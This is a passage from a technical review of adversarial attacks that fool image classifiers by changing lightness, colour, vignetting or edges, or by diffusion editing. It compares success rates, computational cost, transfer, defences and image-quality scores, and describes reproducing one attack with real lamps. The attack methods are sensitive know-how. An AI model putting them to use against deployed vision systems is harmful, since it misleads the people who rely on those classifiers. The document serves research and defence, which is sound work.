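If all 64 numbers are equal, the picture doesn't change. In the plain version of the attack, every θ must be positive, so a tone lighter than another stays lighter. Huang and colleagues found that this version succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than other white-box unrestricted attacks, and they loosened it in two ways.

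They first allowed negative values of θ, which make the curve slope downwards in places. For example, if a curve has four pieces with values of 1, 2, −0.5 and 1.5, a lightness of 50 on the usual scale becomes 75 and a lightness of 75 becomes 62.5, so the darker tone becomes the lighter one.

They also start the search from random values between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of from the unchanged picture, so about a fifth of the curve's pieces slope downwards at the start. In a picture that uses the full range of lightness, such a random curve shifts the middle tones by roughly 5 units on average before the attack has used the classifier.

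The freer curve produced overexposed, underexposed and oddly flat pictures, so Huang and colleagues added two restrictions. One keeps the new lightness between the lowest and highest values in the original picture, so a misty scene without any black or white cannot gain either. This does little to limit changes to a high-contrast photograph, since one black pixel and one white pixel are enough to allow the full range.

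The other restriction is a penalty on flat pieces. Where θ is close to zero, the curve gives a range of different tones nearly the same lightness, and texture disappears. The attack therefore minimises

margin loss − 0.3 · (average size of θ)

which rewards values far from zero. As a measure of flatness this is odd, because the curve depends only on the ratios between the θ values. Doubling all of them improves the penalty term and leaves the picture exactly as it was. The term can still help indirectly. It pushes every positive θ upwards by the same amount, and this makes a bigger relative difference to the small ones. Anyone who rebuilds the attack should also check the sign, since one of the printed equations maximises an expression in which the term would pull θ towards zero.

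The search runs for 100 gradient steps and stores a new version of the picture whenever it fools the classifier.

### What each part of ALA contributes

Huang and colleagues attacked ResNet50 with different combinations of these parts. They scored the images with LPIPS, which measures the distance from the original, and with PIQE and NIQE, which estimate quality from the altered image alone. Lower scores are better on all three.

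| Version | Success (%) | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain curve | 84.33 | 0.072 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Plain curve, range limit | 73.69 | 0.041 | 13.6 | 25.5 |
| Plain curve, flat-piece penalty | 83.65 | 0.066 | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| Plain curve, both restrictions | 73.96 | 0.039 | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| Downward slopes allowed | 94.24 | 0.080 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Random start | 85.56 | 0.097 | 15.4 | 29.4 |
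| Downward slopes and random start | 99.04 | 0.195 | 16.2 | 38.3 |
| Complete ALA | 97.53 | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |

Downward slopes account for most of the gain in success. By themselves they add about 10 points and barely worsen the scores. A random start adds only about one point to the plain curve and about five when downward slopes are allowed, and it raises LPIPS considerably in both cases. Its main benefit is that the images fool other classifiers more often.

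Putting the two restrictions back lowers success from 99.04% to 97.53% and improves all three scores, a good trade. Huang and colleagues describe the plain curve as having low image quality, but it scores better than the complete attack on LPIPS and slightly better on NIQE. Only PIQE favours the complete attack. An attacker who cares most about appearance and only needs to fool one known classifier might prefer downward slopes without the random start, which still succeed 94.24% of the time. The table omits the most interesting variant for this purpose, downward slopes with both restrictions and no random start.

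The plain curve's result also suggests that it is harder to fool a network by changing lightness alone. ACE, which adjusts red, green and blue separately, reached 96.80% against the same network, about 12 points more than the plain curve. Part of this gap may reflect the greater freedom of editing three channels.

### How ALA's success compares

Huang and colleagues ran ALA and four other unrestricted attacks on 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The white-box success rates, in per cent, were:

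| Attack | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 90.64 | 84.11 | 91.35 | 91.98 |
| ACE | 96.80 | 95.72 | 98.92 | 98.34 |
| EdgeFool | 99.27 | 98.54 | 99.16 | 99.39 |
| FilterFool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ALA | 97.53 | 96.19 | 98.97 | 99.14 |

ColorFool is at a disadvantage here because it doesn't use gradients. The other four attacks differ in white-box success by less than five points on any network, which gives little reason to choose one over another. EdgeFool and FilterFool do slightly better than ALA but need far more computation.

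The attacks ranked differently on 1,095 pictures of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. EdgeFool still fooled three networks more than 99% of the time and ALA 96% to 99%, but FilterFool fell to between 90% and 93%. Huang and colleagues ran FilterFool with half the usual number of training rounds. They say this made little difference, although it may have mattered more on scenes.

Neither table includes AVA. Huang and colleagues excluded it because, they argue, vignetting lowers image quality and is uncommon in photographs, which may make viewers suspicious. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that nearly every lens produces some vignetting.

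### Recreating the attack with lamps

An attack that changes lightness might also work in the physical world if someone can reproduce the change with real lamps. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 objects. They photographed each object, ran a simplified ALA on the photograph (16 pieces and no random start), and then moved and adjusted lights until the scene resembled the altered picture. A second photograph from the same position fooled the classifier for 40 of the 50 objects (80%). With so few objects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

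The experiment had no control in which the lighting was changed without ALA's guidance. In Hu's tests, ResNet50 lost accuracy when pictures became much darker or brighter without any attack, and classification of household objects photographed under a few lamps may be even more sensitive to lighting. We cannot tell how much ALA's guidance contributed without knowing how often a random rearrangement of the lamps would have caused a misclassification. Huang and colleagues also do not report how many arrangements they tried for each object.

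Lamps cannot exactly reproduce the curve's effect. The curve changes all pixels of equal lightness in the same way, wherever they are, whereas a lamp brightens the surfaces that face it and leaves others in shadow, even if they looked equally light before. In the one example that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, a cup in front of a bookshelf, the new photograph differed from the first mainly in having darker shadows. It only loosely imitated the altered picture, so the attack's physical success may be due more to the network's general weakness under unusual light than to the particular curve.

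### Whether odd lighting is less suspicious than odd colour

The case for ALA over the colour attacks depends on viewers accepting strange lighting more readily than strange colours. Huang and colleagues argue that lightness changes cannot turn a river purple, that people are used to seeing the same scene under very different light, and that viewers have no original image to compare the result with.

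The point about purple rivers largely follows from the method, which keeps a and b fixed. Huang and colleagues also write that people are insensitive to lightness, but they did not test this with viewers. In fine detail, people are more sensitive to brightness than to colour, which is why JPEG files usually store colour more coarsely. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) accordingly describes an attack that, unlike ALA, shifts colour. The claim about lightness is more believable for broad changes, such as a darker room or a brighter window.

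ALA's curve makes both kinds of change. It can darken a whole scene, but each of its 64 pieces covers only about 1.6 units of lightness, and a piece that slopes downward reverses the order of neighbouring tones. In a clear sky that brightens smoothly towards the horizon, pieces that alternate between upward and downward slopes would produce light and dark bands. No change of lighting produces such bands in a smooth sky, so viewers' experience with varied light gives them no reason to accept them. Banding is probably ALA's typical fault, just as staining is cAdv's, and it should be most visible in skies, walls and skin.

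As further evidence of naturalness, Huang and colleagues compared 100 altered images with their originals using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for how much two collections differ. ALA had the lowest value of the unrestricted attacks, 0.063, followed by EdgeFool at 0.075 and ACE at 0.298. ALA's images are therefore statistically close to unedited ones, but viewers might still not accept them.

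Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this with people when they asked viewers which of two altered pictures they would rather share online. One attack, ReColorAdv, shifts similar colours together and favours changes in brightness over changes in hue. Viewers preferred its pictures to AdvCF's 67% of the time, which fits ALA's premise. But they preferred cAdv's pictures to ReColorAdv's 56% of the time, although cAdv changes colour and not lightness. How carefully an attack chooses its changes may therefore matter more than whether it changes colour or lightness. The four attacks also differ in many other ways, and none of them edits lightness alone. A fairer test would apply curves to L in some pictures and to a and b in others, tune both to the same success rate, and ask viewers who have not seen the originals which pictures look edited.

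## Computational cost

ALA and EdgeFool fool an undefended ResNet50 about equally often, but EdgeFool requires roughly 67 times as much arithmetic per picture. The difference comes mostly from the number of steps, which is 100 for ALA and 5,000 for EdgeFool, and much less from the complexity of the edit.

### What the time goes on

Each step of a gradient-based attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. If the attack trains a small network or steers a ready-made one, each step also includes passes through that network. The cost per picture is roughly

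steps × (forward pass + backward pass, for the classifier and any extra network)

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the network's weights stay fixed, and about twice as much if the attack trains them. A random search skips the backward pass but usually needs more trials.

The number of adjustable values hardly affects how much computation a gradient step takes, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. AVA's version with four lens settings and its version with 50,176 free mask values need the same passes through the classifier. In a random search, however, extra values make it harder to succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that dividing AdvCF's colour curve into more pieces helped the gradient version but made it harder for random curves to succeed.

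Operation counts can be a poor guide to running time. When Zhao and colleagues cut the curve from 64 pieces to 8, the attack took 25% less time and its success rate fell by 15%. The curve accounts for very little of the arithmetic, so the attack probably ran faster because the software handles the pieces one at a time and had fewer to process.

### Operation counts

Huang and colleagues report 5,000 iterations for EdgeFool and 1,500 for FilterFool, "both 10.96 GFLOPs", and 100 iterations with 8.24 GFLOPs for ACE and ALA. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. They don't say whether these figures cover one iteration or the whole attack, but they must be per iteration. ResNet50 needs about 4.1 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 8.2 GFLOPs, to label one picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If 8.24 GFLOPs were the total for 100 iterations, ALA could run the classifier only once.

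The figures also seem to leave out the backward pass. EdgeFool and FilterFool are listed at 2.72 GFLOPs more per iteration than ALA. Their small network has about 32,000 weights and applies each one at 50,176 positions, so a forward pass takes about 3.2 GFLOPs, or 2.7 if the network has one layer fewer. Training the network would take about three times as much.

The table compares the attacks on one scale, for ResNet50 and images of 224 by 224 pixels. The forward-pass totals for ACE, ALA, FilterFool and EdgeFool follow from Huang and colleagues' figures. All other totals are estimates and exclude the segmentation networks that ColorFool and NCF run beforehand.

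| Attack | Steps per picture | Forward passes only (GFLOPs) | With backward passes (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Huang and colleagues ran it | 10 | 82 | 165 |
| AVA | up to 40 | 330 | 660 |
| ACE and ALA | 100 | 824 | 1,650 |
| ColorFool | up to 500 trials | 4,120 | 4,120 |
| NCF | 500 trials, 150 gradient steps | 5,360 | 6,590 |
| SemanticAdv | up to 1,000 trials | 8,240 | 8,240 |
| CW, as Huang and colleagues ran it | 1,000 | 8,240 | 16,500 |
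| FilterFool | 1,500 | 16,440 | 37,000 |
| EdgeFool | 5,000 | 54,800 | 123,000 |

In forward passes alone, EdgeFool uses about 67 times as much computation as ALA, and FilterFool uses about 20 times as much. Including backward passes raises the ratios to about 75 and 22, because EdgeFool and FilterFool also have to train their small network.

How much more computation EdgeFool takes than ALA depends on the target model. MobileNet-v2 needs only about 0.6 GFLOPs for a forward pass, so the small network accounts for most of the computation in each EdgeFool step, and EdgeFool takes about 275 times as much computation as ALA. VGG19 needs about 39 GFLOPs, which lowers the ratio to about 53. Both ratios are estimates that count only forward passes.

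Several rows show upper limits because AVA and the two random searches stop at the first wrong label, while ALA always runs its 100 steps. The *AVA* paper doesn't report an average number of steps. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that SemanticAdv failed on about 11% of pictures against ResNet50, and each failure uses all 1,000 trials. Its average is therefore at least about 111 trials, or about 914 GFLOPs, even if every other picture needed only one.

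### How far to trust the figures for EdgeFool and FilterFool

Huang and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves and limited FilterFool to 1,500 iterations, half the limit in its own paper. The full 3,000 would double its total to 32,880 GFLOPs, 40 times ALA's. Both FilterFool totals are upper limits because the attack can stop early.

They say they also raised the limit on the structure loss from 0.004 to 0.006, but the FilterFool paper doesn't use 0.004 for any filter. The new limit is stricter than the paper's for detail enhancement and looser for log transformation and gamma correction, so it could lengthen or shorten training.

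Only Huang and colleagues give the figure of 5,000 iterations for EdgeFool. In the EdgeFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues describe when training stops, but they don't give a maximum or typical number of iterations. If most images meet the stopping rule early, EdgeFool actually uses well under 54,800 GFLOPs.

### Running times of the filter and colour attacks

Huang and colleagues report that ALA took about 5 hours and FilterFool more than 100 on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070 SUPER, a consumer graphics card. They don't say which pictures or classifiers these times cover, but they give them when discussing a test that attacked 3,000 ImageNet pictures separately for each of four classifiers. If the times cover one classifier, ALA took about 6 seconds per picture and FilterFool more than 2 minutes. If they cover all four, ALA took about 1.5 seconds per picture for each classifier and FilterFool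 more than 30 seconds. Either way, FilterFool took more than 20 times as long, which fits the operation counts.

The papers on AVA, EdgeFool and FilterFool give no running times. Zhao and colleagues timed AdvCF and five other attacks against Inception-V3, using 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels. They ran the attacks on a single Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU.

| Attack | Steps per picture | Seconds per picture |
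|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (noise) | 100 | 10 |
| DDN (noise) | 100 | 10 |
| AdvCF | 100 | 12 |
| cAdv | 100 | 15 |
| ReColorAdv | 100 | 15 |
| ColorFool | up to 500 trials | 40 |

The two noise attacks do little besides running the classifier, so 100 gradient steps take roughly 10 seconds on this card. cAdv's colourisation network adds about 5 seconds. AdvCF's extra 2 seconds are less certain, because the version with 8 pieces took about 9 seconds, 25% less than the 12-second version, and a colour curve can't really make an attack faster than plain noise. ColorFool is slow partly because it failed on about 40% of the pictures and used all 500 trials on each failure.

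AdvCF does nearly the same work as ALA and takes 12 seconds per picture, which fits the estimate of 6 seconds for ALA better than the estimate of 1.5. However, batching could explain the lower estimate. When Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on 25 pictures at a time, it took only about 1 second per picture. That is a difference of a factor of about 12, compared with a factor of four between the slowest and fastest attacks in the table. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they used batches.

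### Comparison with diffusion-based attacks

Many newer unrestricted attacks use a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The attack steers some of these steps so that the finished picture fools the classifier. Zhao, Liang and colleagues, in *ObjectAdv* (2026), timed seven such attacks and two colour attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The results against ResNet50 were:

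| Attack | Type | Seconds per picture | White-box success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectAdv-I | Diffusion | 4.5 | 100 |
| VENOM | Diffusion | 9.3 | 98.7 |
| NCF | Colour | 10.4 | 89.9 |
| ObjectAdv | Diffusion | 15.2 | 99.2 |
| cAdv | Colour | 18.3 | 97.3 |
| AdvDiff | Diffusion | 20.5 | 98.8 |
| Di-Mask | Diffusion | 28.4 | 92.1 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 29.9 | 96.3 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 125.3 | 90.0 |

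ObjectAdv finds the main object in the picture and alters only that region. It steers the last 5 of 50 noise-removal steps, while the faster ObjectAdv-I steers only the last one. The difference in their running times implies that each steered step takes about 2.7 seconds and everything else takes 1.8 seconds. A diffusion attack can therefore save a lot of time by steering only the last few steps.

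Zhao, Liang and colleagues don't name their graphics card, but both sets of timings include cAdv, which allows a rough comparison. AdvCF and ObjectAdv each take about 0.8 times as long as cAdv, ObjectAdv-I takes a quarter as long, DiffAttack 1.6 times as long and ACA nearly 7 times as long. The classifiers differ, and the settings for cAdv may differ too, but the comparison suggests that colour-curve attacks such as AdvCF, ACE and ALA are no longer clearly faster than diffusion attacks. FilterFool takes more than 30 seconds per picture, or even more than 2 minutes, which is as slow as the slower diffusion attacks. The diffusion timings leave out the training of the underlying model, which another organisation has already paid for.

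The timings against two other classifiers are harder to interpret. Nearly every attack took about 5% less time against VGG19 than against ResNet50, and about 5% more against ViT-B, a transformer network. VGG19 needs almost five times as much arithmetic as ResNet50, so it should slow the attacks down, especially those that run the classifier most often. The ResNet50 column is therefore safer to use.

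### When one-time preparation pays off

The break-even point is the computation needed for preparation divided by the computation saved per picture. Both can be measured in gradient steps, each a forward and a backward pass through the same classifier. ALA takes 100 steps per picture and FilterFool takes 1,500.

Warnecke and Rieck's convolution kernel takes 25 passes over 100 to 3,000 photographs, or 2,500 to 75,000 steps. Baia and colleagues' search for a sequence of photographic filters takes about 90,000 classifications without backward passes, equivalent to about 45,000 steps. The noise generator trains for 50 rounds of 65,000 images, which takes 3.25 million steps, not counting the generator's own passes. The table gives the resulting estimates, which leave out the computation needed to alter a picture afterwards.

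| Prepared attack | Preparation (steps) | Pictures needed to beat ALA | Pictures needed to beat FilterFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 100 training photographs | 2,500 | 25 | 2 |
| Kernel, 3,000 training photographs | 75,000 | 750 | 50 |
| Sequence of photographic filters | 45,000 | 450 | 30 |
| Noise generator | 3,250,000 | 32,500 | 2,170 |

The figures for the kernel are for a single training run, but Warnecke and Rieck tried many penalty weights to get kernels of a chosen strength, and each weight needs its own run. With 20 runs on 3,000 photographs, an attacker would have to apply the kernel to 15,000 pictures before it took less computation than ALA. The kernel also fails more often. Trained on 100 photographs, it fooled VGG-13 on 56% of test images, while ALA fooled the similar VGG19 on 99%, so an attacker using the kernel would need nearly twice as many photographs for the same number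 of successes.

When measured in hours, the break-even point also depends on batching. Training normally runs in batches, so comparing its running time with that of an attack that handles one picture at a time can make training appear to need about ten times less computation than it does. On a test set of 3,000 pictures, the usual size in this literature, the noise generator would save enough computation to offset its training when compared with FilterFool, but not when compared with ALA.

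## Transfer to other classifiers and resistance to defences

EdgeFool trains for thousands of steps on a single picture, and that effort is more worthwhile if the result also fools classifiers that weren't used to make it. Researchers who propose appearance changes usually claim that these transfer to other classifiers better than small noise does, and that image filters and retraining do less to stop them. The evidence supports both claims fairly well for several colour attacks, but much less well for vignetting and edge enhancement, partly because the noise attacks in the comparisons were often very faint.

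### Transfer between ordinary networks

Huang and colleagues made images against ResNet50 and gave them to three other networks. The transfer rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (noise) | 6.39 | 4.77 | 6.81 |
| CW (noise) | 10.06 | 9.73 | 10.19 |
| Momentum attack (noise) | 35.17 | 29.83 | 31.97 |
| ColorFool | 19.42 | 31.45 | 36.91 |
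| EdgeFool | 23.65 | 34.05 | 32.63 |
| FilterFool | 28.82 | 43.78 | 37.82 |
| ALA | 28.63 | 44.08 | 43.42 |
| ACE | 41.00 | 61.67 | 58.04 |

Every appearance attack beat PGD easily, but PGD could change each pixel value by only 2 levels. The momentum attack could change each value by up to 4, half the usual 8, because Huang and colleagues wanted its image quality to be close to ALA's. Even with this limit, only ACE beat the momentum attack on DenseNet121.

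They also repeated the test with images made against each of the other three networks, for twelve pairings in all. ACE transferred better than the momentum attack in all twelve, ALA in seven, FilterFool in six, ColorFool in three and EdgeFool in two. On photographs of scenes, ACE transferred better in all six pairings, ALA in four, and EdgeFool and FilterFool in two each. With a noise limit of 8, the appearance attacks would probably have beaten the momentum attack in fewer pairings.

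The FilterFool paper includes a noise attack that transfers better than BIM. It takes a single FGSM step towards the label to which ResNet50 gave the lowest probability. The resulting images fooled ResNet18 48.3% of the time and AlexNet 41.4%, compared with 12.7% and 3.7% for BIM and 35.7% and 51.2% for EdgeFool. SemanticAdv did best, at 54.0% and 77.0%. FGSM always uses the full norm limit, while BIM's small steps can end up with a smaller change. A norm limit therefore doesn't prevent transfer by itself, and much depends on how fully the attack uses it.

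### How much of the transfer comes from the edit itself

Ordinary sharpening explains most of EdgeFool's transfer. A plain nonlinear detail enhancement filter, which uses the same sigmoid formula as EdgeFool, changed ResNet50's label for 29% of pictures. EdgeFool's images fooled ResNet50 at almost the same rate, 27.8% when the attack used ResNet18 and 27.2% when it used AlexNet. An attacker without access to ResNet50's gradients could apparently do about as well with the plain filter.

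FilterFool's imitation of that filter did slightly better, at 33.1% and 32.4%. The gain is clearer for log transformation, where the plain filter changes 6% of labels and FilterFool's transferred images changed 14.6% and 15.4%. Some of this gain may come from FilterFool's semantic loss, which pushes the image away from a whole group of labels. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that it improves transfer by 8% compared with the margin loss. But the more serious errors that this loss is designed to cause often don't transfer. With nonlinear detail enhancement, the images FilterFool made for ResNet50 changed ResNet18's label 40.7% of the time, but moved it to another of the 11 groups only 22.1% of the time.

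ALA's transfer also depends on how strongly it changes the picture. Across Huang and colleagues' eight versions of the attack, every increase in LPIPS distance from the original comes with a higher transfer rate from ResNet50 to VGG19. The mildest version has an LPIPS of 0.039 and transfers 13.51% of the time, while the strongest has an LPIPS of 0.195 and transfers 63.98% of the time. The two restrictions that make the images look more natural lower the strongest version's transfer rate by about 20 points, to 44.08%, but lower its success rate against ResNet50 itself by only 1.5 points.

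By this measure, noise transfers better than lightness changes of the same size. The momentum attack has an LPIPS of 0.051 and reached 29.83% on VGG19. The ALA versions with the closest LPIPS values on either side reached 14.94% (at 0.041) and 22.21% (at 0.066). LPIPS is only a rough guide to what people notice, so viewers might still prefer the ALA images.

### Vignetting

The table in the *AVA* paper gives these transfer rates, in per cent, for NIPS 2017 photographs altered against ResNet50:

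| Attack | EfficientNet | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack (noise) | 13.29 | 16.50 | 12.81 |
| AVA, lens formula | 3.32 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| AVA, free mask values | 20.27 | 21.59 | 23.97 |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 28.35 | 34.33 | 32.31 |

The paper's text gives AVA much higher rates in the same three cases (37.21%, 40.75% and 40.89%). Neither these rates nor the image-quality scores quoted with them match the table. The higher rates may come from an earlier run or from stronger settings. They would put AVA ahead of cAdv, while the table puts it behind.

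The ranking also depends on the images. cAdv transferred better than AVA's free mask in all twelve network pairings on the NIPS 2017 photographs and in eight of twelve on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR10 the free mask transferred better in all twelve, perhaps because cAdv's colourisation network works at 224 by 224 pixels and a 32 by 32 image gives it little information.

The free mask beat the momentum attack in 35 of 36 pairings across the three collections. This is the best evidence that AVA transfers better than noise, but Tian and colleagues don't state the noise limit, so the comparison may have the same weakness as the one in the ALA paper.

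The transfer rates also suggest how often an untuned vignette fools a network, which the white-box results don't show. A lens-formula vignette tuned against another network is roughly untuned for ResNet50. Such vignettes fooled ResNet50 on 3.9% to 5.2% of the NIPS 2017 photographs, compared with 9.36% for vignettes tuned against ResNet50 itself, so darkening alone may account for about half of that 9.36%. The free mask fooled ResNet50 on 16% to 20% of the photographs when the attack had used another network, so most of its transfer must come from the irregular pattern rather than the vignette.

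### Smoothing, compression and brightness correction

In the EdgeFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested whether feature squeezing can detect altered images. This method compares the classifier's outputs for an image and a simplified copy of it. They set the detection threshold so that 5% of unaltered images were wrongly flagged.

When the detector made its simplified copy of each image with a 2×2 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, it flagged 32% of EdgeFool's images against ResNet50 on ImageNet. It flagged 95% of images from P-FGSM, a noise attack designed to protect private photographs, and 99% of those from CW. But it flagged only 40% of images from an ordinary FGSM attack and 14% of SemanticAdv's. When the detector made the copy by reducing the number of colour levels instead, it flagged 2% to 4% of EdgeFool's images, below its false-alarm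 rate on ordinary photographs.

A defender can also run every picture through such a filter and use the label the classifier then gives. In the FilterFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues measured how often ResNet50's label after filtering still differed from its label for the original picture. The table gives the results in per cent. Three bits leave eight levels per colour, and the JPEG figures are quality settings.

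| Attack | No defence | 2×2 median | 3 bits | JPEG 50 | JPEG 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (noise) | 100 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 83.7 |
| FGSM, least likely label (noise) | 85.0 | 71.9 | 79.0 | 68.2 | 83.9 |
| EdgeFool | 98.1 | 39.7 | 56.0 | 51.2 | 69.1 |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 100 | 47.4 | 66.7 | 54.1 | 99.0 |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 100 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 96.5 |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
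| SemanticAdv | 89.0 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 66.2 | 73.7 |

Median filtering weakens EdgeFool more than BIM, as expected if EdgeFool works through fine detail. JPEG compression at medium quality weakens BIM more than EdgeFool. The single FGSM step survives the median filter, the reduction to three bits and JPEG 50 better than any appearance attack in the table. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that content-based attacks are more robust than norm-bounded ones because filters easily remove fine noise. This holds when BIM is compared with ColorFool and SemanticAdv, but not for noise in general.

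The median filter restores the original label for well over half of EdgeFool's images, but the detector using the same filter flags only a third. This is possible because a label can change without a large change in the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives an altered photo of a terrier a 50% chance of being a setter and a 30% chance of being a terrier, and smoothing swaps the two numbers. The label is then correct, but the probabilities have changed by only 0.4 in total, out of a possible 2. Smoothing often changes the output for clean photos by that much, so the detector needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging them.

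The last column shows how far each attack pushed its images past the decision boundary, where the label changes. Saving an image as a JPEG at the highest quality barely alters it, but it lowered EdgeFool's success rate by nearly 30 points. FilterFool with nonlinear detail makes the same kind of edit and lost only one point. Its semantic loss pushes the image away from a whole group of labels, which probably leaves it further past the boundary. The same pattern appears in noise attacks, where a version of BIM that targets the least likely label kept 99.7% of its success. An attack's resistance to mild processing therefore depends heavily on when the attack stops.

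Smoothing also appears to cause some misclassifications itself. SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels, was still counted as successful on 18.0% of images after the 2×2 filter and on 37.2% after a 5×5 filter. The increase suggests that the blur was responsible, because a larger filter should remove isolated pixels at least as well as a smaller one.

The AVA paper does not include such a test. Tian and colleagues instead tried Zero-DCE, a network that brightens underexposed photographs, on Tiny ImageNet pictures altered with the free mask. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

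| Network | Original | After AVA | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.06 | 19.72 | 29.40 |
| EfficientNet | 57.83 | 4.47 | 12.96 |
| DenseNet | 65.33 | 14.60 | 24.81 |
| MobileNet | 49.40 | 0.71 | 10.24 |

Zero-DCE recovered between 16% and 21% of the lost accuracy. Tian and colleagues conclude that AVA withstands vignetting correction, but Zero-DCE corrects dark pictures in general, not specifically the darkening towards the edges that a lens causes. They cite methods designed for vignetting but don't test them. A median filter would be a more revealing test, since it targets the irregular pattern that seems to account for most of the attack's effect.

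### Networks trained on altered images

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence by giving images made against an ordinary ResNet50 to a ResNet50 retrained on BIM's noise. Every attack succeeded less often. DeepFool, which also uses very small noise, and the FGSM variants dropped below 20%, while ColorFool, SemanticAdv and FilterFool with gamma correction stayed above 50%. The gamma correction result is surprising because the same kind of FilterFool image fooled an ordinary ResNet18 only 29.2% of the time. Training on noise may have made the network more sensitive to darkening, but confirming this would require a test with pictures that were only darkened.

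In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues attacked a noise-trained ResNet-50 directly, which should be easier than reusing images made for another network. They chose this version because it was the most robust against norm-bounded attacks. The success rates on 2,966 photographs were:

| Attack | Type | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | Colour | 92.2 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 |
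| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 |

Training a network against noise also stops many unrestricted attacks. SemanticAdv fools an ordinary ResNet50 about 89% of the time, and cAdv nearly always does. Only NCF did about as well against networks trained this way as against undefended ones, and viewers rated its images the most obviously modified among the six attacks.

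SemanticAdv's rate of 14.2% is hard to reconcile with the rate above 50% in the FilterFool paper. The choice of photographs may explain part of the gap. Fazlija and colleagues used only pictures with a single ImageNet object that the network had labelled correctly with high confidence, while Shamsabadi and colleagues chose theirs at random. The two networks were also trained differently. Neither figure should therefore be taken to represent adversarially trained networks in general.

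A defender can also train a classifier on images with these appearance changes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on 12,000 images, half of them ALA images and half ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet pictures with artificial lightness faults rose from 58.93% to 62.01%. The gain is modest, and training on ordinary pictures with random brightness changes might have achieved the same. Huang and colleagues did not report whether ALA still fools the retrained network.

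### Transformers, multimodal models and detection of edited pictures

The papers on AVA, EdgeFool, FilterFool and ALA test their attacks only on convolutional networks, and SCOOTER includes neither vignetting nor edge enhancement. Nobody seems to have tested these two effects on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them, or on multimodal models, which handle both images and text. Other appearance changes, including Song and colleagues' edits from written instructions and the relighting in *Light as Deception*, do fool such models.

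The closest substitute for an edge-enhancement test comes from the 2021 contest that Chen and colleagues describe. One of the three networks in its second stage was a large vision transformer, ViT-Large. The team that finished second overall, GoodAdv, split each picture into spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, and multiplied each frequency by its own weight:

x′ = F⁻¹(W × F(x))

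F is the Fourier transform, which performs the split, and W holds the weights. Ordinary sharpening is a special case in which W raises the high frequencies smoothly. GoodAdv's attack set each weight separately and adjusted the high frequencies fastest, so it resembles AVA's free mask but works on frequencies instead of pixels. It succeeded in 76.04% of attempts in the second stage, compared with 82.76% for the winning team's noise. Chen and colleagues don't break the results down by network, so the rate for the transformer alone could be much lower.

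Multimodal models may be more useful as a defence. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate single images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", at a cost of less than a fifth of a cent each. It gave negative ratings to 89% of SemanticAdv's images, 90% of cAdv's and 95% of NCF's, and positive ratings to about 96% of real photographs. Feature squeezing with a median filter detected only 14% of SemanticAdv's images at a similar false-alarm rate, but the images in that test came from an attack on an undefended network and may have been less heavily recoloured. GPT-4o did worse on diffusion attacks that redraw parts of the scene, detecting 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's.

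Such a detector responds to signs of editing rather than to attacks specifically. The real photographs in this test had no apparent modifications, but many pictures online have been filtered or given a vignette. The detector would probably raise far more false alarms on those.

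## What automatic image-quality scores say

Researchers mostly used simple automatic scores to argue that images from these attacks look natural, though a more complex model such as GPT-4o can now rate a picture for signs of editing. The attacks rank differently depending on the score. NIQE, which both the AVA and ALA papers report, often improves when an attack adds noise.

### Scores that use the original images

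LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", compares the activations that the original and the altered image produce in the same pretrained network:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w · (y − y′)‖²

y and y′ are the activations of one layer at one position, scaled to length 1, and w contains a weight for each filter in the layer. The weights come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. Identical images score 0. Suppose a layer has two filters, both with a weight of 1. If their activations change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the scaled values change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), and this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

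LPIPS measures how different two images are, not how natural either one looks. Photographs of the same street at noon and at dusk have a large LPIPS distance, though both look natural. A small but odd fault, such as a faint band across a clear sky, may hardly raise the distance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a whole collection of altered images with the collection of originals. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives a high value for similar images and a low value for different ones:

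MMD² = average k between originals + average k between altered images − 2 · average k between an original and an altered image

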